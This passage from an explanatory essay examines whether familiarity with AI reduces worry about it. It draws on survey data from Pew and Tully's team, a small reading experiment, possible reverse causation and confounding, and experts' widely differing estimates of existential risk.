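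If unfamiliarity were the main reason for experts' scepticism, Russell's passage should have had a larger effect than Wired's. But the test was too small to settle this, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.84 standard deviations or more, which is very large for five minutes of reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading would have helped somewhat.

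### Which comes first?

People's feelings about AI affect whether they study it. Students who find AI exciting may be more likely to take a degree in it than those who find it sinister. Experts would then be calmer than the public even if their courses had never changed anyone's mind. Worry can also lead people to study AI, as it probably did for some of Field's safety researchers, and then the people who know most about the dangers will be the most worried.

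Part of the link between low scores on the AI test and fear could come from differences between men and women, or from education in general. In one of Tully and colleagues' studies, men scored somewhat higher on the test, and people who did well on it also tended to do well on questions about history, biology, geography and literature. In Pew's survey of the public, 46 percent of men were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 55 percent of women. The comparison of scores and fear that Tully and colleagues report doesn't account for gender or general education.

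Field asked people to rate their own knowledge, which is less reliable than testing them because people easily overestimate how well they understand things. Pew uses an even looser measure, asking people how much they have heard about AI. The share of Americans who said they had heard "a lot" rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 48 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), although the question's wording changed slightly in the last year.

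Over the same period, concern about AI hardly changed. Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, up from 38 percent in 2022, as people were getting to know ChatGPT. The figure was also 52 percent in June 2026. If hearing about AI generally calmed people, concern should have fallen after 2023. But people have heard about the break-in at Hugging Face as well as the matrix calculations in language models, so some of what they heard could have calmed them while the rest alarmed them, leaving overall concern unchanged.

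Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people much either. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that people under 30 use AI more than older people do, but are also more likely to expect it to harm society and themselves. When asked what technology first came to mind at the mention of AI, about three in ten people named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. People who answer the same question about how much AI concerns them may therefore be thinking of very different technologies.

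Other risks are only a partial guide to how learning more about AI would affect people's worry. Field compares scepticism about AI safety to scepticism about climate science, which delayed policies to limit warming. But climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are heating the planet, so somebody who learns more about the climate has an established answer to move towards. AI experts can disagree widely. Field cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who helped to invent modern neural networks and thinks the chance is effectively zero. Slovic found that nuclear power frightened people far more than X-rays did. Engineers could at least respond with the records of reactors that had run for years, but nobody has a record like that for AI more capable than people.
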